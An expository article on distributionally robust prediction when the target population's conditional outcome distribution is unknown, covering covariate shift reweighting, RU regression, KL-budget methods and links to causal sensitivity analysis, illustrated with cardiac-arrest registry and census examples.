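# Distributionally robust prediction when the target's conditional distribution is unknown

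## The problem: predicting where no outcomes are observed

Distributionally robust prediction is a family of statistical methods for training a model on one population (the source) and using it in another (the target), when nobody can check whether outcomes depend on the model's inputs in the same way in both. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on source data, which is sensible if the target resembles the source, but often it doesn't. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns clinicians in hundreds of US hospitals that a patient may be developing sepsis, had an AUC of 0.73 by its vendor's figures but 0.63 on patients at Michigan Medicine (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, *Learning from a Biased Sample*, 2022). AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than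 guessing. A robust method starts from a collection of plausible target populations and picks the predictor whose worst performance across them is best.

In *Distributionally Robust Transfer Learning with Structurally Missing Covariates*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 9,755 patients in a US registry of cardiac arrests outside hospital. The model predicts an outcome Y, whether a patient will leave hospital with good neurological function. Registries in the United States, Singapore, Japan and Korea all record the patient's age, sex and first heart rhythm, and whether anyone witnessed the arrest or gave CPR. These shared covariates are X. The US registry also records a second set of covariates, A, made up of the ambulance's response time, the total dose of epinephrine and the pH of the patient's arterial blood. The Asian registries lack the dose and the pH. Some of their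 sites record response time, but Li and colleagues treat it as missing at all of them for consistency. Any model for Singapore therefore has to predict Y from X alone.

The Asian registries do contain outcomes, which let the researchers score their predictions afterwards. Apart from a small subset used to choose settings, the procedure did not use these outcomes. Good outcomes were much more common in the US data, at 19.3% of patients, than in Singapore (3.1%), Japan (3.4%) or Korea (4.2%).

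### What unlabelled data can identify

Any joint distribution of covariates and outcome splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\, p(y \mid x).$$

P denotes the source distribution and Q the target distribution. Covariate shift is a difference between P and Q in the distribution of the covariates, and conditional shift is a difference in the distribution of the outcome given the covariates. In the US registry, 43.4% of patients had a shockable rhythm, meaning one that a defibrillator may correct, compared with 17.4% in Singapore. Anyone with the Singapore records can measure this covariate shift without seeing any outcomes.

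The second factor, the distribution of Y given X, can't be estimated from the target data, however many X values are collected. If two versions of Singapore had identical patients, but 20% of sixty-year-old men with a shockable rhythm recovered in one and 5% in the other, both would produce any given table of X values with the same probability. The same is true of any other distribution of Y given X. Beliefs about the target's Y given X must therefore come from outside the target data, and in practice they come from an assumption about how the target is related to the source. The methods differ in how strong a relationship they assume.

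### Assuming that the source conditional carries over

The simplest assumption linking the source and target is that outcomes depend on X in the same way in both. Researchers call this the covariate shift assumption. For squared-error prediction, a weaker version can be enough. In *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, Lee and Ma (2025) require only that the conditional means agree, E_P[Y | X = x] = E_Q[Y | X = x] at every x. The two distributions may otherwise differ.

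There is a good case for assuming that the distribution of Y given X is the same in the source and the target. If X contains everything that determines Y, the assumption is close to true by construction. People label photographs by looking at them, so the pixels more or less fix the label wherever the photograph comes from. With tabular data, the assumption becomes more plausible as the analyst adds relevant covariates. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a classifier on census records from West Virginia to predict who has a job, deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. When they included education, a model trained only on West Virginians reached 70% in Maryland, without any worst-case reasoning. A defender can add that every rival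 assumption about the unseen conditional distribution is just as untestable, and that this one gives a single answer with nothing to tune.

If the assumption holds, correcting for covariate shift is mechanical. The target risk of a predictor f is an average over q(x)p(y | x), since the second factor is common to both populations. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns it into an average over the source:

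$$E_Q\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = E_P\big[\rho(X)\,(Y - f(X))^2\big], \qquad \rho(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The factor ρ is the density ratio. The analyst minimises the loss on source data weighted by ρ, so source patients who resemble the target's patients count for more. Shimodaira proposed the method in 2000. Analysts often estimate ρ by training a classifier to tell source rows from target rows and converting its predicted odds into weights.

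Weighting can work very well. In a second experiment, Cai and colleagues drew training data in which people aged 25 or under were heavily over-represented. A model trained on this data was 69% accurate on the general population, and reweighting the same data raised accuracy to 80%.

Reweighting, however, requires the source data to cover the target's covariate values. When the same researchers trained only on people up to 25, they had no older people to weight up and had to collect new data. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this is a problem of definition as well as estimation. The source's conditional distribution is arbitrary at covariate values that occur only in the target, so any measure of how far the target's conditional distribution has moved from it there is also arbitrary.

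Estimated weights bring their own errors. Lee and Ma note that plain weighting is highly sensitive to mistakes in ρ. They study a repair that adds a preliminary regression of Y on X, after which the leading error is a product of the error in the weights and the error in the regression, so one good estimate can make up for a mediocre one. Uneven weights also throw away data. The effective sample size after weighting is

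$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of observations when all weights are equal and shrinks as a few come to dominate. In a simulation with 4,000 training observations, Li and colleagues found an effective size of 3,539 when they got the weights from a classifier and 1,576 when they used kernel mean matching, a method that chooses weights to make the source covariates match the target's. Same data, same purpose, less than half the information.

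Statisticians know how to manage these problems. Conditional shift is different in kind, because a weight that depends only on x multiplies every outcome at that x by the same number. The reweighted source has distribution q(x)p(y | x), with the right covariates and the old conditional. The cardiac-arrest figures give a feel for how much this can matter. Suppose heart rhythm were the only covariate. To match Singapore, shockable patients in the US registry get weight 0.174/0.434, or about 0.40, and the others get 0.826/0.566, or about 1.46. Now make the most favourable assumption possible, that every good outcome in the United States came from a shockable patient. The reweighted rate of good outcomes is then 0.40 × 19.3%, about 7.7%, still more than double Singapore's 3.1%. Age, witnesses and CPR may explain some of what is left. Rhythm alone can't. (For Japan, where only 7.0% of patients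 had a shockable rhythm, the same arithmetic gives a floor of 3.1%, so it doesn't settle the matter there.)

Forcing the covariates to agree can even increase the shift in the conditional distribution. Cai and colleagues studied a neural network that classifies land use from satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. One training method pushes the network towards internal features that look alike in both periods. This reduced the loss due to shift in the features, but the relation between features and labels then differed more between the periods, and the network performed no better than one trained in the ordinary way.

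### How a missing predictor creates conditional shift

The problem with education in Maryland was easy to fix because census records include education, but nobody recorded blood pH in Singapore. Li and colleagues therefore link the populations through a different assumption, which they call conditional stability. They assume that the distribution of Y given both X and A is the same in source and target, while the distribution of A given X may change. Under this assumption, patients with the same age, rhythm, blood pH and drug dose have the same prospects in both populations.

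Write f̄(x, a) for E[Y | X = x, A = a], which the source data can estimate. Averaging over A gives

$$E_Q[Y \mid X = x] = \int \bar f(x, a)\, q(a \mid x)\, da.$$

The first term under the integral is the same in the source and the target but the second is not, so the left-hand side changes whenever the distribution of A given X does. Suppose, hypothetically, that among patients with a particular X the chance of a good outcome is 30% if blood pH is near normal and 5% if the blood is severely acidic. If 60% of such patients in the source have near-normal pH, the source rate is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. If slower care in the target leaves only 10% of them near normal, the rate falls to 7.5%. Although the relation between pH and recovery is the same in both populations, there is still a conditional shift for a model that uses only X.

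Stability limits the rate at this X to between 5% and 30%, whatever the target's distribution of pH, because the rate is an average of those two numbers. If A hardly affected the outcome, the range would be narrow and there would be little to guard against. In the US registry, A matters a good deal. Li and colleagues attribute about 40% of the total importance of the model's inputs to it, and including A raises the AUC by roughly 0.07. An analyst also cannot reconstruct A from the shared covariates. Linear regressions of its components on X explained 3.5% of their variance on average, and a random forest did worse than predicting the mean.

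Stability may not hold in this application. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify it at a site where A is absent. They find it clinically plausible, and they regard the drop from 19.3% to around 3–4% as compatible with it, since the distributions of X and A could have changed enough to produce the drop. But they also list differences in care after the arrest among the causes of the drop. Neither X nor A includes care after admission. If that care changes recovery rates among patients with the same pH and drug dose, the distribution of Y given (X, A) has shifted too, and a method that guards only against changes in A given X does not protect against that shift.

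### How much of the damage is conditional shift

Cai and colleagues built a way to measure it, for cases where some target labels exist. For a fixed model, let R_P(x) be its average loss at covariate value x under the source conditional, and R_Q(x) the same under the target conditional. The two are comparable only at values of x that occur in both populations, so the method defines a shared covariate distribution S with density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is large only where both p and q are. The total change in loss then splits exactly:

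$$E_Q[R_Q] - E_P[R_P] = \big(E_S[R_P] - E_P[R_P]\big) + E_S[R_Q - R_P] + \big(E_Q[R_Q] - E_S[R_Q]\big).$$

Only the conditional distribution changes in the middle term, so that term is the part due to conditional shift. The outer terms measure the effect of changing the covariate distribution under a fixed conditional.

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to census and traffic data. They examined 169 source–target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of them, conditional shift accounted for over half of the fall (their introduction puts the figure at 80%). The seven cases that they single out vary a lot:

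| Data, source → target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share from conditional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mobility, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
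| Income, mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers constructed the shift in the last row by sampling the two age groups in different proportions within one state. Among the natural shifts, moving to another place mostly changes the conditional distribution, while moving seven years ahead in the same data mostly doesn't. Liu and colleagues conjecture that missing variables are the reason. Local economic and political conditions affect people's incomes and differ between California and Puerto Rico, but the census data has no column for them.

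*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expands the same study. Its August 2025 revision covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, and conditional shift is still the most common kind. Zeng, Liu and colleagues, in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, analysed 7,650 pairs from three tabular datasets and also found conditional shift the most common. Covariate shift dominates in images, a contrast that a defender of the covariate shift assumption would predict.

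I would put less weight on the exact percentages. Liu and colleagues' headline figure comes from pairs chosen because accuracy fell sharply, not from a sample of shifts in general. Hongseok Namkoong also co-wrote all these tabular studies and the paper that introduced the decomposition. The shares also depend on which covariates the table includes, as the education example shows.

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) compared treatment effects across 680 studies at 65 sites. They found that adjusting for covariates did not eliminate the differences between sites, though the conditional shift was often smaller than the covariate shift on a standardised scale. They also cite work by Lu and colleagues on welfare-to-work experiments, where changes in covariates explained less than 10% of the discrepancies.

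### The worst-case objective

If equality of the conditionals is too strong and no assumption at all leaves nothing to learn from, the natural compromise is to assume that the target conditional lies near the source conditional. The robust predictor m then solves

$$\min_{m}\; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal U(\delta)} E_Q\big[\ell(Y, m(X))\big], \qquad \mathcal U(\delta) = \big\{Q : Q_X \text{ is the target's covariate distribution},\; D(Q_{Y\mid X}, P_{Y\mid X}) \le \delta \big\}.$$

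Here ℓ is a loss such as squared error, and D measures how far one conditional distribution lies from another. The collection 𝒰(δ) is called the uncertainty set, and the budget δ is the largest deviation from the source that it allows. The inner maximisation finds the target in the set on which the predictor performs worst. At δ = 0 the set contains only the source's conditional distribution, so the problem reduces to learning under covariate shift. As δ grows, the set becomes more likely to contain the real target, but the predictor also has to guard against more targets that will never occur.

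When the covariates A are missing, the adversary chooses the distribution of A given X, and Y then follows the source's distribution of Y given (X, A). Li and colleagues solve a version of this problem that replaces the loss with a different score, and they report better-calibrated risks at all three Asian sites.

Much earlier work, including that of Duchi and Namkoong, put a single limit on how far the joint distribution of X and Y can shift. Sahoo and colleagues argue against this when the analyst knows the target's covariates. Reweighting already handles the shift in X, but a joint limit must still be wide enough to include it. Limiting only the shift in the conditional distribution of Y given X confines the assumption to the part of the shift that the analyst can't observe.

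There remains the choice of D. A large class of options, the f-divergences, has the form

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \int f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right) dP,$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The ratio dQ/dP is how many times likelier an outcome is under Q than under P. If it equals 1 everywhere, the divergence is zero. Taking f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for an outcome with two values is

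$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

In the pH example, the patients' recovery rate is p = 0.20 in the source and q = 0.075 in the target. With natural logarithms, the first term is 0.075 × log 0.375 = −0.074 and the second is 0.925 × log 1.156 = 0.134, so the divergence KL(q ‖ p) is about 0.061. A rate of about 35% has the same divergence from 20%. An analyst who sets δ = 0.061 for these patients therefore allows every recovery rate from roughly 7.5% to 35%, a range that is perhaps easier to discuss with a cardiologist than the value of δ. Reversing the arguments gives a different divergence, KL(0.20 ‖ 0.075) = 0.080.

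KL divergence is infinite if Q allows an outcome that P rules out, so the adversary can change how often observed kinds of outcome occur but cannot add new ones. Setting f to zero when the ratio lies between 1/Γ and Γ, and to infinity otherwise, turns the budget into a cap of Γ on the factor by which any outcome's likelihood can change. Li and colleagues use the energy distance, which is not an f-divergence and compares average distances between draws from the two distributions.

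All of these compare two distributions, but a conditional is a family of distributions, one for each value of x. The analyst can apply the limit separately at each x, as Sahoo and colleagues do in RU regression, or only to the average over x, as Li and colleagues do. Limiting only the average lets the adversary change the conditional a lot for some patients and not at all for others.

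## Bounding the shift at every covariate value

The stricter way to apply a budget is to enforce it separately at each value of x. Sahoo and colleagues argue for this version, starting from how samples become biased. They treat the target as a whole population and the source as the part of it that ended up in the data. One of their examples is a large online survey that overestimated how many Americans were vaccinated. The survey under-represented people without a college education by at least 20 percentage points, which an analyst can see and correct for. It probably also under-represented people who distrust health authorities, but nobody measured distrust.

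Let S = 1 for the people in the sample. Sampling is conditionally Γ-biased if, for every x and y,

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr(S=1 \mid X=x, Y=y)}{\Pr(S=1 \mid X=x)} \;\le\; \Gamma .$$

The covariates may affect the chance of entering the sample by any amount. Among people with the same covariates, though, the outcome may raise or lower that chance by a factor of at most Γ. When Γ = 1, the outcome has no effect on that chance, so the covariate shift assumption holds.

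Suppose that half the people with a certain x are vaccinated, and that 8% of the vaccinated and 2% of the others answer the survey. The average response rate is 5%, so the ratio is 8/5 = 1.6 for the vaccinated and 2/5 = 0.4 for the rest. Since 0.4 is 1/2.5, the smallest Γ that covers this survey is 2.5. At this x, four in five respondents are vaccinated, compared with one in two people in the population.

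Bayes' rule turns the limit on selection into a limit on outcomes. The source's conditional distribution is the target's, reweighted by how easily each outcome gets into the sample:

$$p(y \mid x) = q(y \mid x)\,\frac{\Pr(S=1 \mid x, y)}{\Pr(S=1 \mid x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} \le \Gamma .$$

In the survey, unvaccinated people make up 20% of the sample and 50% of the population, a ratio of 2.5. Sahoo and colleagues also prove the converse. Any target whose likelihood ratio stays within these limits could have produced the source through Γ-biased sampling, provided that p(x)/q(x) is bounded. The converse matters for the cardiac-arrest registries, because Americans are not a sample of Singaporeans. The method needs only the limit on the likelihood ratio, which an analyst can assume without supposing that the source was sampled from the target.

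### The worst case at a single x

Fix one x and one prediction m. The adversary chooses a weight w(y) = q(y | x)/p(y | x) for each outcome so as to maximise the expected loss:

$$\max_{w}\; E_P\big[w(Y)\,\ell(Y, m) \mid X = x\big] \quad\text{with}\quad \tfrac{1}{\Gamma} \le w(y) \le \Gamma, \quad E_P[w(Y) \mid X=x] = 1 .$$

If an outcome has a weight below Γ and another with a lower loss has a weight above 1/Γ, the adversary can raise the expected loss by moving a little probability from the lower-loss outcome to the higher-loss one. No such pair remains at the maximum, so every outcome with a loss above some cut-off has weight Γ, and every outcome with a loss below it has weight 1/Γ.

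The requirement that the weights average to 1 fixes the cut-off. If a share τ of the source's outcomes lies below it, then

$$\frac{\tau}{\Gamma} + \Gamma(1-\tau) = 1, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \tau = \frac{\Gamma}{\Gamma+1}.$$

(The June 2026 draft by Sahoo and colleagues swaps the two shares in this equation but gives the correct quantile.) With Γ = 2, the adversary doubles the weight of the worst third of losses and halves that of the rest, so the worst third of the source becomes two-thirds of the target.

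One of the paper's examples is small enough to solve by hand. At a given x the outcome is y with probability 2/3 and −y with probability 1/3. Ordinary training with squared error predicts the mean, y/3. For any positive prediction, −y is the costlier outcome, so the adversary raises its probability to Γ/3 and leaves 1 − Γ/3 for y. (The cut-off falls partway through the probability of y here, so the weight of y lies somewhere between 1/Γ and Γ.) The best prediction against this distribution is its mean:

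$$m = \Big(1-\frac{\Gamma}{3}\Big)y - \frac{\Gamma}{3}\,y = y\Big(1 - \frac{2\Gamma}{3}\Big).$$

For y = 10, the prediction falls from 3.33 at Γ = 1 to 2 at Γ = 1.2 and 0 at Γ = 1.5. It stays at 0 for larger Γ because a negative prediction would make y the worse outcome, and the adversary would then shift weight toward y.

At Γ = 1.2, predicting 2 instead of 3.33 lowers the worst-case expected squared error from 97.8 to 96.0, but raises the error from 88.9 to 90.7 if the source's probabilities still hold. Both changes are (3.33 − 2)² ≈ 1.8 in size, which is small compared with the error that no prediction could remove.

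The prediction moves towards the midpoint of the two outcomes, which isn't always the cautious direction. When the outcomes are 0 and 1, as with recovery from cardiac arrest, the midpoint is 0.5. For a patient whose chance of recovery in the source is 20%, the same calculation gives a robust prediction of 24% at Γ = 1.2 and 50% at Γ = 2.5. Good outcomes were much rarer in Singapore than in the United States, so this would probably have moved the prediction in the wrong direction for most patients. Expected squared error is highest when the outcome is hardest to predict, so the worst case is the distribution that makes it hardest to predict, whichever way the real target has shifted.

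### The RU loss

With the worst-case weights in place, every loss counts at least 1/Γ, and losses above the cut-off count an extra Γ − 1/Γ. Those losses make up a share 1/(Γ+1) of the source. The worst-case risk at x is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\,E_P[\ell \mid X=x] + \Big(1-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\tau}(\ell \mid X=x),$$

where CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is a measure from finance: the average of the losses above their τ quantile. At Γ = 2 the formula adds half the ordinary average loss to half the average of the worst third.

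This is awkward to minimise directly, because the quantile moves whenever the prediction does. Rockafellar and Uryasev solved that problem for financial portfolios in 2000 by writing CVaR as a minimum:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\tau}(\ell) = \min_{a}\; \Big\{ a + (\Gamma+1)\,E_P\big[(\ell - a)_+\big] \Big\}.$$

The subscript plus sign replaces negative values with zero. The derivative of the bracket with respect to a is 1 − (Γ+1) Pr(ℓ > a). It is zero when a share 1/(Γ+1) of the losses lies above a, so the best a is the cut-off itself. Putting this expression into the worst-case risk gives the RU loss:

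$$L_{\mathrm{RU}}(m, a, y) = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\ell(y, m) + \Big(1-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big)a + \Big(\Gamma-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big)\big(\ell(y, m) - a\big)_+ .$$

RU regression minimises the average of this loss over the source data, choosing the prediction m(x) and the cut-off α(x) together. For a given cut-off, each extra unit of the original loss is weighted by 1/Γ below the cut-off and by Γ above it, which are the adversary's weights. The problem is now a single minimisation, with no maximisation over distributions, and it is convex in m and α whenever the original loss is convex in m.

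Sahoo and colleagues represent m and α by two neural networks and train them together to minimise the same quantity, so the second network isn't an adversary. Training stops early because a network flexible enough to fit every training outcome exactly would leave no losses to reweight. The method loses little statistical efficiency by being robust. If the target functions have smoothness s and there are d covariates, the estimated predictor approaches the ideal robust one at the rate (log n / n)^{s/(2s+d)}, which matches the best possible rate for ordinary nonparametric regression up to a logarithmic factor.

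The paper acknowledges that RU regression conflicts with another kind of robust statistics, which protects against corrupted data by giving outliers less influence. RU regression gives them more influence because a few badly predicted cases in the source might represent a large group in the target. But those cases might also be typing errors, so an analyst with a messy hospital database can't fully protect against both corrupted data and a shift in the target.

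### When the target's covariates matter

The derivation so far treats one x at a time. This is enough if the predictor can take any value at any x, because a predictor that is best at every x is also best on any average over x. For example, the best robust prediction for sixty-year-old men with a shockable rhythm is the same whether they make up 2% or 40% of the target. Sahoo and colleagues prove that one function solves the worst-case problem for every target covariate distribution that stays within the source's support, again assuming p(x)/q(x) is bounded, so a hospital could train the model before knowing where anyone will use it.

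A restricted predictor loses this property because it has to compromise between values of x. Suppose the outcome is 10 or −10 in group 1 and 4 or −4 in group 0, and the positive value has probability 2/3 in both. At Γ = 1.2, the separate robust predictions are 2 for group 1 and 0.8 for group 0, whatever the mix of groups. If the predictor must instead give everyone the same number, the best number is 1.7 when group 1 makes up three-quarters of the target and 1.1 when it makes up one quarter.

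The same thing happens to a linear model or a small decision tree. For such models, Sahoo and colleagues multiply the RU loss by the density ratio q(x)/p(x), so the analyst needs covariates from the target and again faces the familiar problems of estimating weights. The cut-off α(x) should stay flexible even when the predictor is simple, because it is a quantile of the losses, whose spread can vary with x in ways a linear function can't capture. For any choice of α, the average weighted RU loss is at least as large as the true worst-case risk, so a rigid α overstates the risk and can distort the predictor chosen to minimise it.

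### What a joint budget protects against

The alternative is a joint budget, which for likelihood ratios means keeping q(x, y)/p(x, y) between 1/Γ and Γ. The change to the algorithm looks minor: a single number α replaces the function α(x), so one cut-off applies to the losses of the whole population. The change to the predictions is larger. Here are the robust predictions for the two groups above when three-quarters of the source belongs to group 1, as in Sahoo and colleagues' example:

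| Γ | Budget at each x: group 1 | Budget at each x: group 0 | Joint budget: group 1 | Joint budget: group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| 1.2 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Under the joint budget, the prediction for group 0 does not change with Γ. Losses in group 0 are smaller than in group 1, so the adversary divides the probabilities of both outcomes in group 0 by Γ, which leaves their proportion unchanged. At Γ = 1.5 this raises the share of group 1 from 75% to 83%. The predictor already takes the group as an input, so accounting for this change does not improve its predictions. The prediction for group 0 also has no protection against a shift in that group's own outcomes. At Γ = 1.5 the predictions are in the wrong order, with 1.00 for group 1 and 1.33 for group 0, although the outcomes in group 1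 are a scaled-up copy of those in group 0.

A simulation in the same paper shows the problem with a continuous covariate. For x below 6, outcomes fall into two bands, and only 20% of the source outcomes are in the upper one. For x above 6, the outcome is near 10 or near −10 with equal probability, and nothing predicts which. The conditional method moved its predictions below 6 towards the under-sampled band. The joint method's predictions there were almost the same as those from ordinary training, because its adversary could increase the loss more by adding cases from the unpredictable region. In a second simulation, where losses had much the same distribution at every x, the fitted α(x) was nearly constant and the two methods' predictions agreed.

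The joint budget also has to be larger. Shockable rhythms were 2.5 times as common in the US registry as in Singapore and 6.2 times as common as in Japan, so Γ must be at least 2.5 to contain Singapore and 6.2 to contain Japan, even if outcomes depend on X in exactly the same way everywhere. The adversary can then use that larger Γ to shift the outcomes instead. Li and colleagues call sets of this kind overly conservative and poorly targeted, and the criticism seems right for targets with known covariates. A joint budget is still somewhat useful when the analyst knows nothing about the target's covariates and the model is too simple to fit each x separately.

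### A KL budget at every x

The analyst can keep the limit at each x and measure the shift differently. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, use the KL divergence and require

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(Q_{Y\mid X=x} \,\|\, P_{Y\mid X=x}\big) \le \delta \quad\text{at every } x .$$

They study policies, which are rules for choosing an action for each person, such as which of two job-counselling programmes to offer. Y is the reward from the action, so their adversary minimises the expected reward.

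The adversary again chooses weights w(y) that average to 1, now with E_P[w log w] ≤ δ in place of a cap. Attach a multiplier η to the first constraint and a multiplier α ≥ 0 to the second. Setting the derivative of the resulting expression with respect to w(y) to zero gives

$$w(y) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{y+\eta}{\alpha} - 1\Big),$$

and substituting these weights back gives the dual problem:

$$\inf_{Q}\, E_Q[Y \mid X=x] = -\min_{\alpha \ge 0,\; \eta}\; E_P\Big[\alpha \exp\!\Big(-\frac{Y+\eta}{\alpha}-1\Big) + \eta + \alpha\delta \;\Big|\; X=x\Big].$$

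The multiplier α controls how steeply the weights fall as the reward rises, and η makes them average to 1. (This α is not the cut-off in RU regression.) For the hypothetical patients with a 20% recovery rate and a budget of δ = 0.061, the minimum is at α ≈ 0.89 and η ≈ −1.02. These values give recovery a weight of 0.375 and non-recovery a weight of 1.156. The worst-case recovery rate is therefore 0.375 × 20% = 7.5%, the lower end of the range this budget allows.

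For prediction, the negative of the loss replaces Y in the dual. The weights then rise exponentially with the loss, whereas under the Γ budget they take only two values. Both multipliers depend on x, so the learner must fit two functions, α(x) and η(x), by minimising the average of the bracketed expression over the source data. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (Jin, Ren and Zhou, 2022) derives the dual for any f-divergence. The minimisation in this general version also separates across x, so an analyst can estimate the multipliers without knowing the density ratio. When estimating the value of a policy, Wang and colleagues correct for errors in the fitted multipliers.

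The two budgets treat rare outcomes very differently. In the two-point example, a KL budget of 0.059 lets the adversary raise the probability of −y from 1/3 to 1/2, just as Γ = 1.5 does. If an outcome has a source probability of 1%, the same KL budget lets the adversary raise it to 6%, while Γ = 1.5 allows only 1.5%. KL budgets also let the adversary reduce the probability of an already rare outcome to zero. Wang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the lowest reward has a probability below e^{−δ}, which equals 94% at δ = 0.061. A patient with a 5% chance of recovery violates that assumption, so the uncertainty set includes a target where such patients never recover. With Γ = 2.5, their chance of recovery could fall no lower than 2%.

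KL divergence also makes the cost of a joint budget easy to calculate, because it splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_{X,Y} \,\|\, P_{X,Y}) = \mathrm{KL}(Q_X \,\|\, P_X) + E_{Q_X}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_{Y\mid X} \,\|\, P_{Y\mid X})\big].$$

The difference in heart rhythm alone between the United States and Singapore gives a first term of 0.153. A joint budget must be at least that large to include Singapore, and the adversary may leave X unchanged and use the whole budget on the outcomes. If the adversary spreads 0.153 evenly over patients with a 20% recovery rate, it can move that rate anywhere from 2% to about 45%.

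Wang and colleagues compared their method with one designed for joint shifts, using the same δ for both and no covariate shift. On simulated data with δ = 0.1 and 19,500 observations, their policy had a worst-case reward of 0.168, compared with 0.062 for the other method's policy. This large advantage is unsurprising because their method maximises worst-case reward. They also drew shifted reward distributions at random from the edge of the uncertainty set and recorded the worst result. The gap was much smaller in that test, with 0.217 for their policy and 0.202 for the other.

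### The same bound in causal inference

Statisticians used bounds like these long before anyone trained predictors with them. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer, because a gene could make people more likely both to smoke and to develop the disease. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered with a calculation in 1959. As Jin and colleagues recount it, such a gene would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the observed association, and no one thought that plausible. Calculating how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion is called sensitivity analysis.

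The version closest to RU regression is the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. Let T = 1 for people who received a treatment and let U be everything unmeasured that affects both treatment and outcome. The model assumes that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr(T=1\mid x)\,/\,\Pr(T=0\mid x)}{\Pr(T=1\mid x,u)\,/\,\Pr(T=0\mid x,u)} \;\le\; \Gamma .$$

To estimate the effect of the treatment, the analyst needs to know the outcomes that untreated people would have had under treatment. The data include these people's covariates but not those outcomes, so the treated group is a labeled source and the untreated group is an unlabeled target. By Bayes' rule, the odds ratio above equals the ratio of the two groups' densities of U given x, so a bound on the odds ratio also bounds the likelihood ratio of the outcome under treatment. *Data-Driven Influence Functions for Optimization-Based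 Causal Inference* (2022) also uses this step. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) proves that Tan's model is a special case of a distributionally robust problem.

The causal model uses odds where Sahoo and colleagues use probabilities, because the targets differ. The causal model's target is untreated people, the part of the population outside the source, whereas the target of a biased survey is the whole population, including respondents. Causal analysts also mostly want upper and lower bounds on an average effect, while RU regression produces a predictor. The mathematics still carries over, and Dorn, Guo and Kallus used the same result of Rockafellar and Uryasev to compute bounds on treatment effects.

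### Is a bound at every x too strong?

An old criticism of Tan's model in causal inference also applies here. The bound must hold for every x and every value of the unmeasured variable, so the most extreme case in the population determines Γ. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, illustrate this with a job-training programme in which motivation strongly affects enrolment among people with plenty of free time and hardly affects it among people with none. As they strengthened the effect of motivation, the smallest valid Γ rose to 19, although the odds ratio was far closer to 1 for most people. The true average outcome under treatment was zero, and a lower bound based on the average strength of confounding came much closer to it than the bound based on Γ.

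Sometimes no Γ is large enough. Jin and colleagues consider an unmeasured, normally distributed variable U that shifts the log-odds of treatment in proportion to its value. The odds ratio is exponential in U and has no upper limit, so the marginal sensitivity model gives no informative range. Yet the KL divergence between the treated and untreated groups is only about 0.2 when the coefficient on U is 1, and about 0.6 when it is 2.

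Researchers who generalize experimental results to new populations, a problem close to prediction in a new hospital, have raised the same objection. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022) criticises marginal sensitivity models as conservative because they rely on the largest error in the selection probabilities. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) describes the difference in terms of norms. Tan's model limits the maximum of the error, while a variance-based model limits a weighted average of its square, which can give narrower bounds. In prediction, the equivalent of a wide bound is a heavily hedged prediction. A cardiologist might be willing to say that patients in Singapore resemble American patients on the whole, but might hesitate to say so for every combination of age, sex and rhythm.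 If an analyst raises Γ until it covers the most unusual combination, the predictions for all other patients change too.

The Γ budget limits the shift for every outcome and at every x. A KL budget at each x removes the first limit, which is enough to answer the part of the objection based on the normal variable in Jin and colleagues' example. It doesn't help with the job-training programme, where the problem is concentrated among people with a lot of free time. But the derivation of the worst case doesn't require Γ to be the same at every x, so an analyst who suspects a larger shift in one group can give that group a larger budget and leave the others unchanged.

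The second requirement also has benefits that partly make up for its strictness. Because the limit holds at each x, the worst-case problem splits into separate small problems, and a flexible predictor needs no information about the target's covariates. Zhang and Zhao note that their average constraint loses this separation and makes the optimisation harder. The guarantee is also stronger because, if the bound is correct, it limits the expected loss for each kind of patient, while an average over the population can hide a very bad result for a small group.

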